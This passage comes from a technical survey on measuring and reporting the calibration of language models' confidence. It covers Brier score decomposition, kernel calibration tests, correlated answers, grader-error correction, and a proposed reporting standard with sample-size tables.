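$$\text{Brier} = \text{outcome noise} + \text{information hidden by the score} + \text{mapping error}$$

Mapping error is the average squared distance between confidence and the calibration curve, and it is the only part of the Brier score that recalibration can remove. If the example model had reported 90% confidence every time, its Brier score would be 0.17. Recalibrating it to 80% would lower the score to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because anyone who knew the type of question could predict every outcome.

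To detect such errors, Dey and colleagues adapt the kernel calibration error, which multiplies the residuals of pairs of answers, by making the weight depend on features of the questions as well as on confidence. With one answer to each of J questions, the statistic is

$$\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j)\,(Y_i - C_i)(Y_j - C_j),$$

where $k(x_i, x_j)$ measures how similar questions i and j are. In the example, the residual is −0.8 on conversion questions and +0.2 on the rest. If every pair gets a weight of 1, the products average zero. If only pairs of the same type count, the average is 0.2² × 0.64 + 0.8² × 0.04 = 0.051, which reveals the problem.

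The test judges whether a value is too large to be chance by centring each question's contribution, multiplying it by a random number with mean zero, and recomputing the statistic many times. In seven simulated settings with no systematic error, it gave false alarms 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It also detected errors in two groups that cancelled at every confidence level, which a test using only confidence missed.

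The test finds only errors related to the chosen features, and the evaluator has to choose those features before looking at the audit data. An evaluator who reads the wrong answers, notices several about time and then tests for "questions about time" will get too many false alarms.

Evidence from Dey and colleagues suggests that real models have such hidden structure. On 3,270 yes/no questions, they used four open models' internal activity and answer probabilities to predict whether their answers were correct. They then reduced these predictions to an order-preserving function of the original confidence. This worsened the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models, with joint intervals that excluded zero. On a set of science questions, they could establish a loss for only one model.

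### Several answers to one question

The forecasting study's 3,020 forecasts answer only 302 questions, and attempts at the same question may succeed or fail together. When each question has m answers whose residuals have correlation ρ, the effective sample size for estimating overall accuracy or the net gap is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to 302 questions with ten answers each. The last column gives the approximate noise floor for ten equal-mass bins if C(1 − C) averages 0.2 and all ten answers to a question fall in the same bin. The floor is lower if a question's answers are spread over several bins.

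| Correlation between answers to the same question | Effective number of answers | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,020 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1,079 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 549 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 302 | 6.5 |

The probe's ECE of 4.4 points would be clear evidence of miscalibration if the forecasts were independent, but a calibrated probe could easily have an ECE that high if the correlation were 0.5. The evidence that the model is overconfident is stronger. On a nearly identical set of questions, its mean stated probability was about 50% and its accuracy was about 37%. Even if each question counted only once, the standard error of that gap would be less than 3 points.

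Ignoring the correlation also makes significance tests reject too many calibrated models. With a correlation of 0.5, a test of whether mean confidence equals accuracy would reject 40% of them instead of 5%. RADAR avoids this by averaging within each question and multiplying only across different questions.

To compute a confidence interval, the evaluator should resample questions and keep all the answers to each one together, as Sarfati et al. and Wang et al. do. This accounts for the correlation between answers to the same question, but the upward bias of bootstrapped ECE still needs a separate correction.

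### Mistakes in grading

Every calculation so far assumes that the grades are right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows how wrong grades bend the calibration curve. Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and a right answer with probability b, regardless of the model's confidence. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + (b - a) \times \text{true accuracy}.$$

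A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a = 0.05 and b = 0.90. If the five-level model were perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy would be 52% at 55% confidence and 86% at 95% confidence. The model would look overconfident by an amount that rises steadily from 3 to 9 points, and the ECE would be 6.3 points even with unlimited data. Grading more answers would make this false result look more certain, and a majority vote among several graders does not generally remove the bias.

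If the evaluator knows a and b, the correction is simple. Replace each grade A, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

and compute ECE as usual. In the example, a pass becomes 1.12 and a fail becomes −0.06. The corrected grades have the right average in each bin, but their noise is about a fifth larger than that of the original grades.

Finding a and b is harder. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five mistakes. In all five, the software had rejected a correct mathematics answer because of its formatting. The error rate was 2.5% overall, but about 10% among the roughly 50 grades from the part of the software that graded those answers, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%. Rejecting 3% to 22% of correct answers would lower a calibrated model's measured accuracy at 95% confidence by 3 to 21 percentage points. An audit of this size can reveal a grading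 problem but is too small to correct a reliability diagram.

Without trusted grades, the evaluator can estimate several graders' error rates from their patterns of agreement. This requires three or more graders, or two graders and two groups of answers with different true accuracies. It assumes that graders make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Language models used as graders may break that assumption, because models trained on similar text are likely to share misconceptions.

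A model grader's errors may also depend on the confidence of the answer, for example if it marks wrong answers as correct more often when their tone is assertive. The simple correction would then fail because a and b would vary across the diagram. To check for this, people would have to regrade a random sample of answers at each confidence level.

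## A standard for reporting calibration claims

A calibration score depends on the sample, the bins, the confidence signal, the prompt and the grading. A reader who sees only the score can't tell how much each contributed. Researchers have proposed several ways to report more. The standard below combines their proposals with a rule specifying the evidence each kind of claim needs. Recommendations without a named source are specific to this standard.

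### Existing proposals

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, every major leaderboard to have a column for it, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a methodological gap, like missing training settings.

A column of plain ECEs would mislead readers because benchmarks differ in size. With ten equal-mass bins and confidences near 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 8 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval and about 1.4 points on the 5,000 problems of MATH. The column therefore needs debiased estimates, or at least the noise floor next to each ECE.

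Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, covers the statistics of ordinary benchmark scores. When several questions concern the same passage, Miller advises treating each passage as one unit when computing the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions this way tripled the standard error. Miller also recommends publishing the number of groups and comparing models question by question. The formulas are for averages, so they apply directly to the Brier score and to the net gap between mean confidence and accuracy, but not to ECE.

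Some calibration studies already follow this advice. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of language models that grade student work. They computed intervals by resampling whole students and compared confidence signals on the same responses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together and fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

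Reporting guidance in medicine goes further. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic research, calls reporting calibration essential for models that output probabilities, and asks for confidence intervals on all metrics. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends four: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

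### Should proper scores replace ECE?

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that evaluators should judge models by proper scoring rules instead of calibration metrics. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. They explain the score as the loss a user ends up with after making the best decision for the stated probability.

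The Brier score shows how this works. Suppose a user accepts answers with confidence of at least t. This is the best threshold if accepting a wrong answer costs t and rejecting a right one costs 1 − t. For an answer with confidence C, the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^C t\,dt = \frac{C^2}{2} \ \text{ if it is wrong,} \qquad \int_C^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-C)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it is right.}$$

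The Brier score is twice the average of this loss over the answers, so it measures how useful the confidences are to users whose thresholds vary widely.

Judged by Brier score, a miscalibrated model can be more useful than a calibrated one. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second model, also right 70% of the time, gives half its answers 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the rest 55% confidence and gets 50% right. It is overconfident by 5 points throughout, but its Brier score is lower (better), at 0.1725. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy and ECE would choose the first model.

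Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics are useful only during development, to show whether recalibration would help. For this purpose they propose calibration loss, the amount by which recalibration improves a proper score. If nobody can change the system, they see no practical reason to report its calibration.

The argument is convincing for choosing between models, but its last step goes too far. A person who reads "95%" needs to know how often answers with that stated confidence are right, and a Brier score does not provide that. The score is also a poor test of a calibration claim, since the five-level model's calibration gaps barely affect it.

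Evaluators should report both a proper score and a calibration error. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the Brier score and another proper score as its main measures and equal-mass ECE as a secondary one, so that giving every answer the same uninformative confidence can't score well. Chidambaram and Ge add that the calibration measure should match the proper score; for the Brier score, that is the squared calibration error.

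### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model is miscalibrated | A test chosen beforehand rejects perfect calibration |
| The model is calibrated | The upper confidence limit for its error is below a margin fixed beforehand |
| Model A is better calibrated than model B | The interval for the paired difference in their errors excludes zero |
| Training changed calibration | The same kind of interval, using the same questions and prompts before and after training |
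| The model knows what it knows | Calibration within the margin and discrimination better than chance, both confirmed on a new kind of question |

Evaluators should test whether a model is miscalibrated by simulating outcomes from the model's own confidences. This avoids assuming that answers are spread over all the bins, when stated percentages usually fall in a few. Sun and colleagues used a formula that makes this assumption to test four open models on 100 business-ethics questions from MMLU. With 20 bins, the ECEs were 37.3, 13.9, 9.0 and 7.2 points, but the last three models were not significantly miscalibrated. The result for the second model is less certain than it looks. For a 5% test of this size, the formula's limit on a calibrated model's estimated root-mean-square error is about 13 points. If the answers filled only five bins, with confidences near 80%, the correct limit would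 be about 9.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval for calibration error touches zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. But that rewards small tests. Judging the model by the interval's upper limit would not, because a small test raises that limit. Afrin and Shihab write that "Non-rejection is not approval." Their test for failed recalibration had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure, even with 1,024 labelled examples.

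The margin should depend on how people will use the model. Suppose a company checks every answer below 95% confidence and can tolerate 8 errors per 100 answers given at 95%. Its margin at that confidence level is 3 percentage points, because a calibrated model would make 5 errors per 100.

To test whether one model is better calibrated than another, the evaluator computes the debiased squared error of each and takes the difference. They then repeatedly resample whole questions, keeping both models' answers together, and compute the standard deviation of the resampled differences. The interval extends two standard deviations on each side of the original difference. The usual percentile interval is less suitable because resampling noise shifts its centre. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that its percentile intervals for smooth ECE need not contain the estimate. The recommended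 interval can be up to about 1.7 times too wide when both models are nearly calibrated, which makes false claims less likely.

Leaderboards also need a correction for multiple comparisons. The 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* form 105 pairs, so about five would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those the user doesn't report.

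When researchers claim that training changed a model's calibration, a useful control is to measure the same model twice, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Any change detected between those two measurements is a false alarm. A before-and-after comparison covers only two versions of one model, so researchers should repeat the training several times before making a claim about the training method.

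*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows why a claim that a model "knows what it knows" needs separate evidence of calibration and discrimination. A model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, so its estimates helped rank the problems. The overconfidence is clear, but the evidence of discrimination is weak because, with only nine successes, the 95% interval for that AUROC runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

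Whether the questions are of a new kind matters because recalibration often fails to transfer. Afrin and Shihab tested language models that grade answers on eight kinds of task. Recalibration fitted on one task had a harm rate of 34% on another, compared with 9% for a simple adjustment that used 16 graded examples from the new task. A high AUROC on the new task is not evidence that the calibration carried over, because AUROC measures only ranking.

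### What to publish

| Item | Details | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | Type of signal, exact prompt, scale and temperature | Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense for the type; the rest is this standard's |
| Grading | Rule, grader and results of a human check | This standard |
| Questions | Number of questions, groups and answers per question; possible overlap with training data | Miller for questions and groups; the rest is this standard's |
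| Refusals | Number of refused or unreadable replies and how the evaluator scored them | This standard |
| Estimator | Name, bins or bandwidth, and treatment of ties | This standard |
| Noise floor | Average score of a calibrated model with the same confidences | This standard |
| Interval | Computed by resampling whole groups of related questions | Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues |
| Brier score | With an interval | Chidambaram and Ge for a proper score |
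| Discrimination | AUROC with an interval | *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* for AUROC |
| Diagram | Consistency bars, the number of answers behind each point, and separate histograms for right and wrong answers | The same medical review for the histograms; the rest is this standard's |
| Data | Question number, group, confidence and grade for every answer | This standard |

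Refusals can distort scores whether evaluators count them or leave them out. *ConfidenceBench* replaces each refusal on its four-option questions with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. This works for the Brier score, but it lowers the calibration error, because a random answer at 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated by construction. If a model is overconfident by 20 points and refuses half the questions, its ECE drops to about 10. Evaluators should include refusals in the Brier score, leave them out of the calibration error, and report how many there were.

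How many answers to sample per question depends on the signal. For agreement among samples, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that 10 to 20 samples were enough for stable calibration estimates. If the target is the model's chance of success on each question, rather than whether one answer is right, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number needed. For a question the model gets right half the time, about 100 answers give an interval of 10 percentage points on each side.

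For other signals, new questions are usually more useful than repeated answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of measured accuracy. Asking four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters.

The interval has to cover the choice of questions as well as random variation in the answers. The error bars in *ConfidenceBench* show only how the scores varied over three runs of the same 200 questions. Its best two models both scored 0.103, and its human volunteer scored 0.105. With 200 questions, the standard error of such a score is probably about 0.01, so the difference of 0.002 is weak evidence that the models and the volunteer differ in calibration.

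Automatic grading adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval for accuracy that accounts for the grader's errors, which the evaluator estimates from a set of human-checked answers. The size of that set limits the precision, even with unlimited test questions. Suppose a grader accepts 90 of 100 answers known to be right, and 5% of wrong ones. After correction for these errors, an accuracy of 95% would be uncertain by more than 6 points in each direction.

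Overlap between test and training data makes a model look better calibrated. Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set of an image classifier, and the estimated calibration error fell. It was close to zero when they used only training images, because the classifier had learned to give the right answers almost 100% confidence.

The data file is the most important item, since other researchers can use it to recompute nearly everything else. It doesn't need to contain the questions, so developers of private benchmarks can publish it too.

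### A default estimator and a check

The default estimator is the debiased squared error, reported with its square root in percentage points. It corrects for noise at any level of miscalibration and corresponds to the calibration term of the Brier score. If a model uses a limited set of confidence values, each value should have its own bin, but values with fewer than 20 answers should be merged with a neighbouring value. For continuous confidences, the default is ten equal-mass bins with ties kept together.

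Sun and colleagues' interval is a reasonable choice when the questions are independent. It performed well in their simulations with various numbers of bins, except with ten bins in one setting. If questions come in groups, the evaluator should multiply only residuals from different groups and find the interval by resampling whole groups, as for a paired difference.

The second estimator, V-ECE, is on average no larger than the true average gap, which is never larger than the root-mean-square gap. A V-ECE clearly above the default estimate is therefore a sign that errors are cancelling inside the bins and that the evaluator needs finer bins. *Calibration without Ground Truth* runs a similar check with three bin counts and smooth ECE.

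Evaluators should depart from the default in these cases:

- Users round the confidence or act on a threshold. The bins should then match what users do.
- The test has fewer than about 200 answers. The net gap between mean confidence and accuracy is then the only calibration measure worth reporting.
- A regulator or customer needs a guarantee that holds at any sample size. The bounds from Ciosek and colleagues provide one, but they need millions of answers to be tight.

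The Brier score should be computed from the individual answers, not by summing its binned terms. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that with ten equal-width bins, the sum of the terms for stated confidence differed from the actual score by 0.003 to 0.006, which is two to four times the five-level model's entire calibration term.

### How many questions to ask

For B equal-mass bins, a noise floor of f requires about

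$$n \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{vB}{f^2}$$

answers, where v is the average of C(1 − C). The table uses ten bins. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how many answers a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 80% needs for an 80% chance of showing that its root-mean-square error is below the stated size.

| Error (points) | Noise floor, confidences near 60% | Noise floor, near 80% | Noise floor, near 95% | To show the error is smaller, near 80% |
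|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 610 | 410 | 120 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 1,100 | 340 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 3,800 | 2,500 | 760 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 41,000 |

Showing that an error is below a certain size therefore takes about four times as many answers as lowering the noise floor to that size. These figures all assume that the answers are independent. If the answers come in related groups and this triples the standard error, as it did for accuracy on DROP, the evaluator needs about nine times as many answers.

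Small samples are enough to detect very poor calibration, such as the error that Sabir and colleagues measured with only 50 answers.

### The report for the five-level models

Suppose both five-level models stated their confidence as a percentage, answered each independent question once and refused none. Before the test, the evaluator chose a margin of 5 points for the root-mean-square error. Parentheses contain 95% intervals.

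| Measure | 500 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per level | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Noise floor | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Debiased squared error | −0.00025 | 0.0013 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0 points (0 to 5.4) | 3.6 points (2.4 to 4.7) |
| V-ECE | about 2 points | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy minus mean confidence | −1.4 points (−5.1 to 2.3) | −1.4 points (−2.6 to −0.2) |
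| Test of perfect calibration | p = 0.26 | p ≈ 10⁻¹² |
| Brier score | 0.175 (0.156 to 0.193) | 0.175 (0.169 to 0.180) |
| AUROC | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75) | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.72) |
| Supported claim | Neither "miscalibrated" nor "calibrated" | Miscalibrated, but within the 5-point margin |

In the larger sample, V-ECE is slightly above the default estimate, but noise could easily account for the difference. Neither report supports the claim that the model knows what it knows, because the evaluator tested only one kind of question.

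### When two people disagree about a plot

Two people who read the same diagram differently can follow these steps.

1. Each writes down a claim about the calibration curve, including the range of confidence, the direction of the error and the margin.
2. They choose a test for each claim and agree on what result would support it.
3. If either claim comes from a pattern in the plot, they test it on new questions. If they can't get any, they correct for the other patterns they might have noticed.
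4. They compute the results. If neither claim has enough support, they work out how many more answers they need.
5. If someone sees a pattern that no agreed test covers, such as points that seem to follow two separate curves, they show a lineup to people who have not seen the plot.

One reader might claim that the five-level model's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of its confidence at every level, and another that the model is overconfident when its confidence is 95%. With 5,000 answers, the intervals and tests described earlier support both claims.

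The 500 answers support neither claim. To test the second, the readers could collect about 225 new answers to which the model assigns 95% confidence. If the true accuracy of such answers is 91%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. The model gives a fifth of its answers at that confidence level, so they would need about 1,100 new questions.

If researchers disagree about which bins to use, they can compute the debiased error with each choice. If only the finer bins show a clear error, its importance depends on how finely users distinguish between confidence levels.

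A hospital and a trivia app can reasonably choose different margins for the same model, and no calculation can settle a disagreement between them. Each should therefore publish its margin with the result.

### Objections

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most benchmarks already provide the two things a calibration score needs, a confidence and a grade, so developers who object to the cost may need little extra data. Where a benchmark lacks the confidence, asking the model for it takes few requests. *ConfidenceBench*, for example, used about 9,000 to test 15 models three times each. Free software such as *evalci* handles grouped questions and calculates how many questions a comparison needs. The main expense is a large enough set of questions. A developer who cannot afford one can still report the results and make a weaker claim.

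Outside evaluators often can't obtain token probabilities because many companies don't provide them. They can instead use the percentages a model states or the agreement among its sampled answers, as long as they limit their claims to the signal they used. Developers have their models' token probabilities, so they should publish the calibration results based on them.

A developer could also game the standard, most simply by giving every answer the same confidence, as in Chidambaram and Ge's mean replacement. The resulting AUROC of 0.5 would reveal this. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score to catch this kind of failure.

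Padding the test with easy questions is harder to catch. If a model has an ECE of 10 points on 1,000 hard questions, adding 9,000 that it answers correctly with nearly 100% confidence lowers its ECE to about 1 point. The added questions also improve the Brier score and probably the AUROC. Readers can detect the padding if the published data include the source of each question.

The objection that a shared default could fix the field's conventions too early is strongest for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Lin and colleagues describe the conventions for measuring agents' uncertainty as "still fluid" and prove that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task. For example, suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with 95% confidence and a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60% if errors are independent, but it can be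 anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how often errors occur in the same run. Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration at several checkpoints, and find that pooling them can hide overconfidence late in a task.

For now, the default should apply only to single answers that graders can mark right or wrong, and it may be a poor choice even for those. If evaluators publish the confidence and grade for every answer, researchers can rescore old results with a better estimator without running the models again.
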